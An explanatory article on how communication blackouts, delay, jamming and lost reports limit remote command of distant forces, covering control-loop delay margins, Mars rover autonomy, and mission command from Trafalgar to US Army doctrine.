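# Communication blackouts and the limits of remote command over distant autonomous forces

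## What a communication blackout does to command

A communication blackout is a period in which orders or reports cannot pass between a centre and its distant forces in time to matter. The centre is the headquarters or government that holds authority over the forces, which may be ships, patrols, submarines, spacecraft or drones. Blackouts can happen when distance delays signals, hills or seawater block them, an enemy jams them with stronger interference at the receiver, or relays break or come under attack. When nobody can ask the centre, the person on the spot, called the local commander, usually decides what to do, though increasingly a machine may decide. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to presume that most of its future operations will take place where connectivity is poor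 or nonexistent.

### Subspace radio and the ansible

In the science fiction series *Star Trek*, ships and their headquarters talk by subspace radio, which sends signals faster than light through what /Film's *What Is Subspace Communication On Star Trek?* describes as a made-up extra dimension of space. A signal travels about 22.65 light years before a relay has to boost it, so the network depends on many unmanned relay stations. According to *Subspace communication*, an entry in the fan encyclopedia Memory Alpha, Starfleet (the series' space navy) uses the link mainly to send orders to captains on deep-space assignments and to receive their reports. Even so, in the episode "Balance of Terror", a message from a hostile border takes three weeks to reach headquarters, so a captain at the border who asked for instructions would wait about six weeks.

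No faster-than-light communication link exists, and physicists know of no way to build one. According to the Vatican Observatory, the speed of light is, to the best of our knowledge, an ultimate limit for communication as well as for travel. This is because, under Einstein's theory of relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two events came first if the events are too far apart for light to get from one to the other in time. Some observers would therefore see a faster-than-light signal arrive before it was sent. With two such links in relative motion, a sender could receive a reply before sending the original message.

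Quantum entanglement cannot carry messages faster than light, though fiction writers often use it that way. Two entangled particles give correlated results however far apart they are, but each result on its own is random. The person measuring a particle cannot choose the result, and so cannot use it to encode a message. The correlation shows up only when the two sides compare results over an ordinary channel. Wormholes are a speculative exception, and nobody knows how to make one.

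In *Blackout*, a shared story by the *Star Trek* fan-fiction group Bravo Fleet, the sudden loss of subspace disables long-range communications, sensors and faster-than-light travel across half the galaxy for about three months. No standing orders cover the case. Captains answer whatever distress calls reach them, often out of contact with the chain of command, and in many places a captain becomes "the highest local Starfleet authority". The invaders who caused the blackout had prepared for it and can still travel and communicate by a route of their own. The story illustrates the problem well because authority passes to whoever is there without anyone deliberately handing it over, and only one side loses contact.

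Ursula K. Le Guin imagined nearly the reverse. She coined the word "ansible" in her 1966 novel *Rocannon's World* for a device that carries messages between stars instantly, while people can travel only slower than light. Distant worlds in her books can consult one another at once, but sending an official or a soldier between them takes years. They form a loose league because an empire would need a way to enforce its orders as well as send them.

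### Who may decide, and who can correct

Military writers divide the work of a centre into command and control, and a blackout affects the two differently. Air University's *Command and control terms of reference* summarises US joint doctrine as defining command as a commander's lawful authority over subordinates, and control as managing and directing forces. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control*, a 1996 manual that the Corps still lists as current, defines command the same way but treats control as feedback, the flow of information about an action's results that lets the commander adjust the next action. The manual's notes trace this idea to *Cybernetics*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

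A communication blackout immediately ends central control, because headquarters receives no reports and cannot tell whether its last order worked. Formal command continues. An admiral, for example, still has authority over a distant captain, who remains bound by law and by the orders already received. But the admiral cannot use that authority without contact, so the captain has to make the decisions.

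Some of the centre's influence survives a blackout. In one manual, the U.S. Marine Corps counts training, practised drills and a commander's clear statement of purpose as command and control established in advance, because they shape what people do later without further messages. It also leaves some tasks entirely to computers, such as steering a missile in flight, which requires corrections too quick and precise for a person.

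The manual's chapter *Command and Control Theory* models the process as a loop of four steps: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. A fighter pilot can go through all four alone. When the person deciding is far from the action, the loop gains two steps, and both need a working link. The force has to report what it observes to the centre, and the centre has to send its decision back as orders. The force then acts and observes the result.

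If reports stop while orders still get through, the centre keeps making decisions from increasingly outdated information, and may send a company to attack a hill that the enemy left an hour ago. If orders stop while reports still arrive, the centre can watch a mistake unfold but can't intervene. If both stop, the force has to make decisions by itself, with only its own view of events.

Even an unbroken link can defeat the command loop if it is slow. A report takes time *d* to reach the centre, the centre takes time *t* to decide, and the order takes another *d* to reach the force, so it arrives 2*d* + *t* after the report was sent. Every order therefore responds to a situation at least as old as the round-trip delay, 2*d*. That does no harm if the situation doesn't change, but it can be ruinous against an opponent. An enemy who decides on the spot avoids the round-trip delay, and *Command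 and Control Theory* argues that the side that completes its loop faster gains with every turn, while the slower side's actions fit the real situation less and less.

Each person or office that relays a report delays and distorts it a little. The same chapter lists three remedies. Commanders can go and look for themselves, rely on subordinates who understand them without long messages, or let the person on the spot decide. Only the last two are much use to a centre that has lost contact. The chapter opens with a starker version of the choice, from the military historian Martin van Creveld. An organisation with less information than its task requires can either increase its capacity to process information or redesign itself and the task to need less. Van Creveld held that no third course is conceivable. A centre that expects blackouts can therefore invest in better links or organise the force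 to do without them, and in practice it will do some of both.

### Four conditions short of a good link

How much the force has to do without depends on how the link fails. Four conditions are worth keeping apart.

With delay, every message arrives, but late. *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone* (IBTimes UK) reported that on 18 November 2026 the NASA probe became the first human-made object to reach one light-day from Earth. A command now takes 24 hours to reach it, and the reply takes another 24. Suzy Dodd, the project's manager, explained in Strickland's *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026* (2025) that a "good morning" sent at 8 a.m. on Monday would get a reply at about 8 a.m. on Wednesday.

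A low-bandwidth link may deliver messages promptly, but it can carry only a little data, enough for a short order but not for a video feed. *Mitigation Strategies for Communications Network Discontinuity for C2 in Tactical Environments* (Chan, Santry and Hawkins, 2025; "C2" is command and control) describes units that begin by talking and have to switch to typed chat when their radios can no longer carry speech.

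Contact can be intermittent. According to NDTV Profit's *Voyager 1 Is Now One Light-Day From Earth* (2026), Voyager 1 stopped responding for 48 hours in late October 2026, and then the connection came back on its own. On the ground, much shorter gaps can still do damage. Chan and colleagues give the example of a platoon leader who reports the platoon's position every minute from an area with patchy coverage. When some of the reports fail to arrive, the commander's information about the platoon's position is late or wrong.

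In a complete denial of communications, no messages get through. On the night of 24 July 2025, the satellite internet service Starlink failed worldwide, and Ukrainian military units lost it for two and a half hours, according to Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Ukraine's forces relied on thousands of Starlink terminals for battlefield communications and some drone operations, partly because the system had stood up well to jamming. Reuters reported that the cause was an internal software failure, so no enemy action was involved. Robert Brovdi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down across the entire front. The outage completely denied only one service, and units with other radios could still use them.

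The military label for such conditions is DDIL, which Daniels spells out as "denied, degraded, intermittent, and limited". The acronym matches the four conditions only roughly, since "limited" usually refers to bandwidth and delay has no letter of its own, so it has to be counted as "degraded". In the Modern War Institute's *Reimagining contested communications*, Tom Gaines and Alex Suh, two US Army communications officers, argue that soldiers have come to treat DDIL as all or nothing, so that a unit either cannot communicate at all or operates as usual. Exercises reinforce this habit because the controllers announce that every system is down, and some of the staff, who have seen this before, carry on and wait for that part of the exercise to end. Gaines and Suh would keep an occasional total blackout, but would more often cut a staff's bandwidth or deny it certain frequencies, so that people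 have to choose which messages matter and work through their backup channels.

Drawing on the war in Ukraine, they also point out that a unit must often decide whether it *should* transmit, because the enemy may detect the signal. Some silences are therefore deliberate. Chan and colleagues call these planned breaks, and their examples include a unit that cuts its connections to hide and a drone that flies behind a mountain. A planned break leaves time for delegation, which means giving a subordinate or a machine the authority to decide within stated limits. An unplanned break may leave none. Soldiers often do not realise that their radios have stopped working properly, so a platoon may take the silence to mean that its orders stand.

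A partly failed link can also mislead the centre, or at least leave it uncertain. On 14 November 2026, a few days before Voyager 1 reached a distance of one light-day from Earth, NASA's engineers found that the probe's carrier signal (the bare radio wave on which data normally travels) was still reaching an antenna in Australia but carried no data. They could infer from the carrier that the probe was keeping its antenna pointed at Earth and that its transmitter worked, but they learned nothing about the state of its instruments.

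### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy use the same loop to describe the human's position when a machine does the acting. A human is *in the loop* if the machine must wait for their approval before it acts, for example before each attack. A human is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while the human watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

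When the human is somewhere else, keeping them in or on the loop depends on the communication link as well as the machine. If a drone needs its operator's approval to fire and the link fails, approval cannot arrive and the drone should hold its fire. If a drone may fire unless its operator objects, it can carry on after the link fails because no objection can reach it. The human on the loop is then out of the loop, although nobody decided on that change. Either drone may act differently if its designers have given it some other lost-link behaviour, a programmed response to the loss of its control signal.

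A poor link has the same effect, but milder. An operator who must approve a strike from one blurred image is formally in the loop but has little information to judge by.

Steckler's August 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, finds that drone autonomy is improving but still requires significant involvement from pilots. Blackouts increase the need for autonomy. The uses of AI that Daniels recommends for contested conditions include autonomous systems that keep tracking a target after losing contact with their operator.

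### What a cut-off unit can do

Whether a person or a program decides, a unit that has lost contact has four basic choices. It can stop, return, continue with its last order, or use its own judgement. A captain with orders to escort a merchant convoy through a strait at dawn would face these choices after losing contact with headquarters at midnight.

If she stops and waits, she avoids making anything worse on her own authority, but the merchant ships may enter the strait at dawn expecting an escort that is not there. Returning to where her radio last worked gives headquarters the chance to direct her again, but leaves the strait unguarded in the meantime. If she continues with her last order, she does what everyone else has planned around. That is a mistake if headquarters called off the convoy at one in the morning, or if the two governments agreed a truce. Using her own judgement lets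 her respond to things only she can see, such as fresh mines in the channel, but she may be unaware of a decisive fact. For example, she may open fire on patrol boats whose government is negotiating with hers at that moment.

The four choices cannot be ranked in general, because how much harm each mistake does depends on what the unit does and who relies on it. A survey drone that stops loses an afternoon's work, but an air-defence battery that stops may leave a city undefended. The captain also has to guess why she has lost contact, since a broken aerial, a jammer and the destruction of her headquarters may all sound the same but call for different responses. Armies that practise mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the purpose and leave the method to them, try to make the fourth choice safer, but the captain still does not know what headquarters has learned since midnight.

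Ukrainian drone crews faced a version of this choice during the Starlink outage. One drone commander told reporters that his unit had postponed several combat missions, according to the broadcaster Polskie Radio. Brovdi wrote that other crews flew combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. He called for more varied means of communication. Extra links would make such outages rarer, but crews would still need a way to decide which missions to fly if every link failed.

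## How much delay and interference remote control can bear

An extra link helps only if its signals arrive soon enough and often enough for the operator to steer by. Engineers can calculate the longest workable delay, which depends on what the operator is steering.

### Delays from Earth orbit to Mars

A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where it circles the Earth once a day and so stays at one point in the sky. According to the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, a signal takes 239.6 milliseconds to travel up to the satellite and down to a station directly below it, or 279 milliseconds for stations at the edge of the satellite's view. An operator steering a drone through the satellite faces twice that delay, between 0.48 and 0.56 seconds for the round trip, plus the delay from the equipment at either end.

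The table below lists distances and delays for the Moon and Mars from the Canadian Space Agency's *Distances between Earth and the International Space Station, the Moon and Mars*. Published delays for Mars vary slightly. One NASA page gives 4 to 24 minutes each way, but light would cover the distances on that page in about 3 to 22 minutes. In the NASA study *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd also calculate a maximum of about 22 minutes each way.

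| Link | Distance | Round-trip delay |
|---|---|---|
| Geostationary satellite | 36,000 to 42,000 km up to the satellite | 0.48 to 0.56 seconds |
| Moon | 384,400 km | 2.5 seconds |
| Mars at its nearest | 55.7 million km | 6 minutes |
| Mars at its farthest | 401.3 million km | 44 minutes |

About every 26 months the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, an alignment called solar conjunction. The Sun's disc is only about half a degree wide in the sky, but the charged gas around it distorts radio signals that pass nearby, so disruption starts well before the Sun blocks the view. How long the disruption lasts depends on the radio frequency. McBrayer and colleagues treat the lower-frequency S-band as unreliable when Mars appears within 4 degrees of the Sun, and the higher-frequency Ka-band only within 1 degree. For the conjunctions from 2034 to 2049, they find that Mars spends an average of 2.9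 days within 1 degree of the Sun, 11.8 days within 2 degrees and 19.6 days within 3 degrees.

During the most recent conjunction, NASA planned to have no contact with any of its Mars missions from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026, a gap of 18 days. It had lost contact with MAVEN, a spacecraft orbiting Mars, on 6 December, and the conjunction interrupted engineers' attempts to restore it. A relay spacecraft on the Earth's orbit, well ahead of the planet or well behind it, could pass signals around the Sun. McBrayer and colleagues estimate that the detour would add about five minutes each way.

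### Why late corrections make things worse

Suppose an operator is trying to hold a drone over a fixed point in a gusty wind. When it drifts left on her screen, she steers right. If the video is delayed, she is still steering right when the drone is back over the point, so it overshoots, and she corrects the overshoot late as well. The swings die out if the delay is short, but with a longer delay each swing is bigger than the last.

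Control engineers can calculate where the one case turns into the other. Suppose the drone sways from side to side in a regular rhythm, and the operator or an automatic controller answers each sway with a correction. The response is strong for slow sways and weak for very fast ones. At a frequency in between, called the *crossover frequency* (*ω*), the response is exactly as strong as the sway.

Every correction lags behind the sway to some extent, even on a perfect link, because motors and airframes take time to respond. If the total lag reaches half a cycle, a push to the right that should have cancelled a swing to the left arrives when the drone has already swung right, and pushes it further. The *phase margin* (*φ*) is the additional lag that the loop can take at the crossover frequency before this happens. A delay of *τ* seconds adds a lag of *ωτ*, measured in radians (a full cycle is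 2π radians, or 360 degrees). The loop is on the edge of instability when *ωτ* = *φ*, so the longest delay it can tolerate, the *delay margin*, is

*τ* = *φ* / *ω*

A control loop with a phase margin of 60 degrees (π/3, or about 1.047 radians) and a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second (about one sway every three seconds) has a delay margin of 1.047 / 2, or about 0.52 seconds. That is roughly one round trip through a geostationary satellite. A 60-degree margin is healthy, since Mirkin's *Introduction to Control (00340040) lecture no. 10* gives 45 to 60 degrees as the rule of thumb for a well-designed loop. A controller that works well over a cable could thus become unstable when moved to a satellite link.

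Since 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle, the same calculation shows that any loop with that margin needs a delay shorter than a sixth of the period of the sway at crossover. Through a link to the Moon, such a loop could suppress only sways that take longer than about 15 seconds. For Mars, the limit is 36 minutes at its closest and more than four hours at its farthest. A loop that slow could not steer a vehicle around a rock, but it could manage a battery's charge over several days.

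The phase margin alone is a poor guide to how much delay a loop can tolerate. Mirkin compares two loops that both have a phase margin of 135 degrees. One has a crossover frequency of 0.1 radians per second and tolerates 23.6 seconds of delay, while the other reacts a hundred times faster and tolerates 0.236 seconds. Designers therefore have to trade speed against delay tolerance. In an exercise in the online course notes *Delay and delay margin*, making the controller's response ten times stronger cuts the delay margin from 3.49 seconds to 0.296.

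The formula holds only if the loop is stable to begin with, has a single crossover frequency and responds weakly to very fast disturbances. A vehicle that vibrates at some natural frequency may have several crossovers, and the designer then has to check each one, because the crossover with the largest phase margin may not be the last to fail.

Some machines are unstable without constant correction, like a broom balanced on a fingertip. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, proved that beyond a certain delay, no standard linear controller can keep such a machine stable. Most multi-rotor drones are of this type and would tumble almost at once if left alone, so the computer that keeps them level has to be on board. The remote pilot tells the drone where to go through a slower control loop.

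Even the slower loop can be too fast for a satellite link, especially near the ground. For years the US Air Force kept crews near the runway to take off and land its Predator and Reaper drones by direct radio link. Crews in the United States took over by satellite once the drones were airborne.

### Move and wait

Unlike the controllers in these equations, people can notice the delay and change how they work. In the early 1960s Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, engineers at MIT, asked volunteers to pick up and position objects with a simple remote-controlled hand that responded after a delay of roughly one to three seconds. Without instruction, the volunteers avoided the growing swings by making a small move, then stopping to see the result before making the next one. Sheridan and Ferrell called this strategy "move and wait".

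Waiting to see the result of each move before making the next helps the operator avoid mistakes, but it is slow. Each move adds at least one round-trip delay, so a task that needs *N* moves takes longer than it would on the spot by about *N* times the delay. Ten moves add 25 seconds on the Moon. On Mars they add at least an hour, and more than seven hours when the planet is farthest away. The strategy can work well where the delay is short and the terrain doesn't change. In 1973, Soviet crews on Earth used a series of still television pictures to drive the Lunokhod 2 rover about 39 kilometres across the Moon in under five months.

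Delays too short to be worth waiting out can still make control slower and less accurate. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware reported on people who moved a cursor to targets on a screen with lags of about 8 to 225 milliseconds. At the longest lag, people took 64% more time and made more than three times as many errors as at the shortest. Lag slowed them more when the target was harder to hit.

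Surgery gives some idea of how much delay people accept when mistakes matter. In a 2014 experiment, Song Xu and colleagues had 16 medical students cut tissue and drive needles on a robotic-surgery simulator. The delay ranged from zero to one second in steps of a tenth of a second, in random order, and the students did not know which delay they had. Completion times and errors rose steadily with delay. Every student judged delays of up to 300 milliseconds safe. Between two thirds and three quarters accepted 400 to 500 milliseconds, and fewer than a fifth accepted 800 or more. The delay over a geostationary link is slightly longer than most of them would accept. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a fibre-optic cable under the Atlantic, with a total delay of about 155 milliseconds.

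Operators can also work from a prediction. In 1993 a German team on the ground controlled ROTEX, a robot arm aboard the space shuttle *Columbia*, through a delay of five to seven seconds and caught a small object floating freely in the cabin module. Their computer calculated where the object would be when the command arrived and moved the arm to meet it. This worked because a floating object moves predictably. An enemy vehicle may change course during the delay, which makes prediction less reliable and move and wait far less useful in combat than on the Moon.

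### Drowning the signal

A jammer only has to drown out the operator's signal at the drone's receiver. Engineers compare the two by the *jammer-to-signal ratio*, the power that reaches the receiver from the jammer divided by the power that reaches it from the operator. In free space, with nothing in the way, a radio wave spreads over four times the area at twice the distance, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. If the two transmitters have equally good aerials and use the same band, then

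jammer-to-signal ratio = (jammer's power / operator's power) × (operator's distance / jammer's distance)²

Suppose an operator with a 1-watt transmitter is 5 kilometres from the drone, and a 10-watt jammer is 1 kilometre from it. The jammer gains a factor of 10 from its extra power and a factor of 25 (5²) from being five times closer, so its signal at the drone is 250 times as strong as the operator's. To match the jammer from the same distance, the operator would need a 250-watt transmitter, which would also make him much easier to find.

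Distance gives the target's defenders an advantage. Suppose a jammer is beside the target, 6 kilometres from the operator, and a drone flies straight towards it. At the halfway point, the jamming that reaches the drone is 10 times as strong as the operator's signal. Two kilometres further on, it is 250 times as strong, so the link is worst on the final approach, when the operator most needs it.

Jamming also affects the two directions of the link unequally. The drone receives commands 1 kilometre from the jammer, while the operator receives video 6 kilometres from it. If the drone also transmits at 1 watt, and the jammer covers the video band with another 10 watts, the ratio of jamming to signal at the operator's end is 10 × (5/6)², or about 7 to 1. With radios that could cope with 7 to 1 but not with the 250 to 1 at the drone, the operator would still receive video but could no longer control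 the drone. Its lost-link behaviour would then determine what it does.

A link can survive a high ratio of jamming to signal. Some radios spread each piece of data over a far wider band than it needs, following a pattern that the receiver knows. The receiver uses the pattern to recombine the signal, while the jammer's noise stays spread out. Spreading the data a thousandfold would turn a 250 to 1 disadvantage for the operator into a 4 to 1 advantage. The same band would then carry roughly a thousandth of the data it otherwise could, so a short order may get through where video cannot. This is one way that a unit ends up with a low-bandwidth link instead of a dead one. An aerial that picks up little from the jammer's direction also helps.

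Over real terrain, signals close to the surface usually weaken faster than the square of the distance, and a hill may block the operator's signal to the drone but not the jammer's, or the reverse. An operator on low ground can easily do worse than the formula predicts, and a jammer on a mast or an aircraft can do better than one in a valley.

### When only some reports get through

Jamming, hills and crowded networks often block only some messages. The faster a situation goes out of control between messages, the fewer a controller can lose.

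In 2004, Bruno Sinopoli and colleagues calculated how much measurement loss a Kalman filter can tolerate, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*. A Kalman filter is the standard method for estimating a quantity such as a vehicle's position from a stream of imperfect measurements. In the simplest case, the filter tracks one number, and any error in it grows by a factor *a* at each time step without a new measurement. If *a* is 1.5, an error of 10 metres becomes 15 metres after one lost measurement, 76 after five and 577 after ten. When a measurement arrives, the error shrinks again. In the paper's model, each measurement arrives with probability *p*, whether or not the previous one did.

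Long runs of lost reports are rare, but the error grows fast during them, and the result depends on which effect wins. The chance of losing *j* reports in a row is (1 − *p*)^*j*, and over that run the squared error grows by a factor of about *a*^(2*j*). The product of the two is [*a*²(1 − *p*)]^*j*. If the quantity in square brackets is less than 1, longer runs contribute less and less to the average, which stays finite. If it is 1 or more, the average squared error grows without limit. So the error stays bounded only if

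*p* > 1 − 1/*a*²

For *a* = 1.5 the threshold is 1 − 1/2.25, so the filter needs more than about 55.6% of the reports. A slower system with *a* = 1.1 needs about 17%, while one that doubles its error at each step needs more than 75%. The threshold does not depend on the accuracy of the sensors, so a better camera makes each report more precise but cannot make up for too few reports.

Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, argues that the threshold's apparent sharpness is partly a result of averaging squared errors, which gives enormous weight to the rare, very long gaps. Averaging the plain size of the error instead lowers the threshold to 1 − 1/*a*, which is one third for *a* = 1.5. If 45% of reports arrive, the same filter then has a finite average error but an infinite average squared error. The stricter threshold seems right for keeping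 two aircraft apart, where a single gross error can kill people. A headquarters that only wants a rough idea of where its trucks are could use the lower one.

If the unit in the example reports twice as often, the error grows by a factor of only about 1.22 between reports, and the stricter threshold falls from 55.6% to 33.3%. But this assumes that losses are independent of one another, and a jammer or a hill tends to block many reports in a row. Doubling the number of reports sent during the same ten-second gap doesn't help, because they are all lost. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2010) calculates the threshold for a very general class of linear systems that track several quantities at once, again with independent losses. According to the paper, its method extends readily to losses that come in clusters.

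### How the Mars rovers drive

Mars rovers have operated with delay for longer than any other ground vehicles, and no one on Earth can steer them directly. *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rovers for NASA, describes how human planners have directed them for 28 years. The planners study the terrain and the rover's condition, sketch a route as a chain of waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the whole plan at once. This is a form of move and wait in which the rover carries out a day's work and the planners look at the results before they write the next plan.

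The more a rover can do within one plan, the less the delay slows it down. Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, has a navigation system called AutoNav that photographs the ground ahead, builds a three-dimensional map of the hazards and picks a path around them while the rover keeps moving. Earlier rovers had simpler versions and made little use of them. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, drove themselves for about 5% of their total distance, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the share at about 6.2% for Curiosity, which landed in 2012, and at about 90% for Perseverance up to its 1,312th Martian day. By October 2026 Perseverance's share was above 90%, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another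 world* (2026).

NASA (2026) reported that on 11 October 2026 Perseverance became the vehicle that has driven farthest on another world, with 45.22 kilometres to Opportunity's 45.16. Opportunity took almost 15 years to cover that distance and Perseverance took five and a half. Self-driving explains much of the difference, but Perseverance also has a nuclear power source, while Opportunity relied on solar panels. A fairer comparison is a single boulder field that Perseverance crossed in about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023). Its longest drive in one day, on 19 June 2025, covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, an average of only about a metre and a half a minute (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record*, 2025).

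Onboard navigation also lets the rover drive over weekends and holidays, when nobody on Earth is planning. For these periods the team sends plans that last several days. In one early three-day plan, NASA reported, Perseverance drove 509.75 metres without any intervention from the ground. Such a plan is harder to write than three one-day plans because uncertainty builds up and the planners cannot correct the first day's errors on the second. AutoNav detects large rocks and steep slopes well, but it does not recognise sand, in which a rover can get stuck. The planners therefore mark sandy areas on the rover's map beforehand as keep-out zones, and AutoNav chooses a path that avoids them.

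In December 2025 JPL's engineers used Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic, to do part of the planners' work. They gave it the orbital images and slope data that human planners use. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. The engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

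Claude planned the drives on Earth, and people checked the plans, so the rover still depended on its control centre as much as before. Claude replaced human effort in planning, and a team that can write plans faster can write longer ones. JPL roboticist Vandi Verma expects such tools to help rovers make drives of a kilometre or more. Matt Wallace, who manages JPL's Exploration Systems Office, also imagines similar intelligent systems running on the rovers themselves.

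Even Perseverance stops driving during solar conjunction. Beforehand, engineers send each Mars spacecraft a list of simple commands that will last a few weeks, according to JPL's *NASA’s Mars Fleet Lies Low With Sun Between Earth and Red Planet*. They then stop sending commands, although some signals might still get through. In JPL's *What's Mars Solar Conjunction, and Why Does It Matter*, Roy Gladden of JPL explained that they stop because a spacecraft could act on a command corrupted by the Sun's interference. During the 2023 conjunction, Perseverance stayed parked and kept collecting limited data. NASA can choose the safest option because a parked rover loses little by waiting. Astronauts on Mars could not stand down in the same way, as McBrayer and colleagues point out, and every crewed mission they modelled would face about two to three weeks without reliable contact.

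## Orders given before contact is lost

NASA can leave a parked rover with a few weeks of simple commands because little changes around it in that time. A commander who expects to lose contact in wartime has a harder job, because the enemy's actions will also affect what happens next. The orders have to remain useful to a subordinate even after the plan in them no longer fits the situation.

### What such an order contains

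The captain in the earlier example is to escort a merchant convoy through a strait at dawn on Thursday, and she loses contact at midnight. Her headquarters expects jamming, so on Wednesday evening it sends her orders she can follow without asking further questions.

The orders begin with the purpose. The merchant ships carry fuel for an island whose power station will run out on Friday night. Knowing this, the captain can judge whether a different route or a later arrival would still get the fuel there in time.

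The orders then set limits. The captain may not enter the neighbouring country's waters, or fire on its patrol boats unless they fire first. These limits protect things that matter to headquarters but that she cannot see from the bridge, such as a negotiation.

She uses her priorities to decide what to give up when she cannot have everything. The merchant ships matter more than her own ship, and delivering all the fuel late is better than delivering half of it on time.

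Headquarters also names the conditions that change the plan. If the commander finds mines in the main channel, she may use the northern one. If she loses two of her three escorts, she must turn back. Each condition has to be something she can observe. "If the enemy decides to close the strait" would be useless, because only the enemy knows when that has happened.

Finally, her authority expires at noon on Friday. If the convoy has not entered the strait by then, she takes it back to port and waits. She needs only a clock to follow this order, and from noon on Friday headquarters can negotiate knowing that she will not start a passage. But she may have to turn back when she is an hour from the entrance and the way is clear.

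### Detailed orders, standing rules and commander's intent

Many real orders lack some of these parts. If the captain's lookouts found fresh mines in the main channel at three in the morning, an incomplete order would give her less guidance on what to do.

A captain given only a detailed order would know that she must weigh anchor at 5:10, take the main channel at ten knots and reach the island by eleven. If the channel turned out to be mined, she would have to sail into the mines or disobey. The order would not help her decide whether the cargo is worth the risk, or how late she could arrive.

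A standing rule is an instruction that applies to every captain on every operation. One such rule might tell a captain who finds mines to anchor and call for minesweepers. Whoever wrote it assumed that her radio would work. If she is leading a fuel convoy to an island and her radio is out, following the rule keeps the convoy off the mines, but nobody hears her call, and the island runs out of fuel while she waits.

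Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. In this case, the intent is to have fuel on the island by Friday night and the merchant ships intact. Knowing this, the convoy commander can send a boat to check the northern channel, take the convoy through it slowly and arrive on Thursday evening.

Knowing the intent behind her orders helps her less when she cannot see the decisive change. Suppose there are no mines, but at one in the morning the two governments agree a truce that bars warships from the strait. She sails at dawn and breaks the truce, however well she understands the purpose of her voyage. If headquarters knew on Wednesday that a truce was possible, it could have told her to enter the strait only after receiving a code word. But she would then have had to stay out if she heard nothing, so jamming alone would have been enough to leave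 the island dark.

Giving a convoy commander discretion also makes her harder for her own side to predict. Aircraft and shore batteries that expect the convoy in the main channel may mistake ships in the northern channel for the enemy's. Headquarters can reduce that danger by naming the northern channel as the alternative in everyone's orders.

| What the captain has | Mines in the main channel | A truce she has not heard of | Friendly forces nearby |
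|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed order | Sails into the mines or disobeys | Breaks the truce | Know where to expect her |
| Standing rule | Anchors, and the fuel is late | Breaks the truce | Can predict her if they know the rule |
| Commander's intent | Finds another way through | Breaks the truce | May mistake her for an enemy |

### From Trafalgar to US doctrine

In 1805 Admiral Horatio Nelson gave his captains both a statement of intent and a standing rule. In late September, over dinners aboard his flagship *Victory*, he explained how he meant to fight the French and Spanish fleet. He would attack in columns, cut the enemy's line and overwhelm its centre and rear before the ships at its head could turn back to help. He put the plan in writing in a memorandum of 9 October, which also gave his second-in-command, Cuthbert Collingwood, full direction of his own column. In case smoke hid the signals,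 Nelson added the standing rule that "no captain can do very wrong" if he places his ship alongside an enemy's.

At Trafalgar on 21 October, a musket ball struck Nelson about half an hour after *Victory* reached the enemy line, and he died some three hours later. His captains fought on without needing him, taking or destroying 18 of the 33 enemy ships and losing none of their own.

The French admiral, Pierre de Villeneuve, had given his captains much the same advice. He told them not to rely on signals that smoke might hide, and said that a captain who was not under fire was not at his post. Yet the ships at the head of his line sailed on for more than an hour before they turned to help. The light wind made turning slow, but his crews were also less well trained. Many of them had been shut up in port while British crews spent years at sea on blockade. Nelson could also use a crude rule that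 would have been a poor one for Villeneuve, because British gunners fired faster and would probably win most fights at close range.

After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, reformers began to train its officers to act without waiting for orders. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, commanded armies that moved by rail along widely separated routes, and his telegraph seldom reached the troops who were fighting. Under his 1869 instructions for senior commanders, orders were to be shorter and more general the higher the headquarters, with each level below adding only the necessary detail.

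Moltke's system of training officers to act on their own initiative caused him trouble in August 1870, at the start of the war with France. At Spicheren, one of his divisional generals attacked a strong position on his own initiative because he believed the French were leaving it. Other Prussian commanders heard the guns and marched to help. They won, but lost more men than the French did and upset Moltke's plan to trap a larger force. Moltke kept the system even though these officers had acted as their training encouraged them to, unable to see the larger plan they were spoiling.

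German officers argued over this approach for decades under the name *Auftragstaktik*, which English-speaking armies later adapted as "mission command". The US Army adopted much of it in its 1982 field manual, written for a war in which Soviet forces would jam its radios. In ADP 6-0, a doctrine manual of 2019, the Army bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Subordinates two levels down should be able to understand the intent, so that a company can still work towards a brigade's purpose if it loses contact with the battalion between them. The manual calls for decentralised execution "appropriate to the situation", so a commander can still decide that a situation requires tighter control.

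### Whether better links breed dependence

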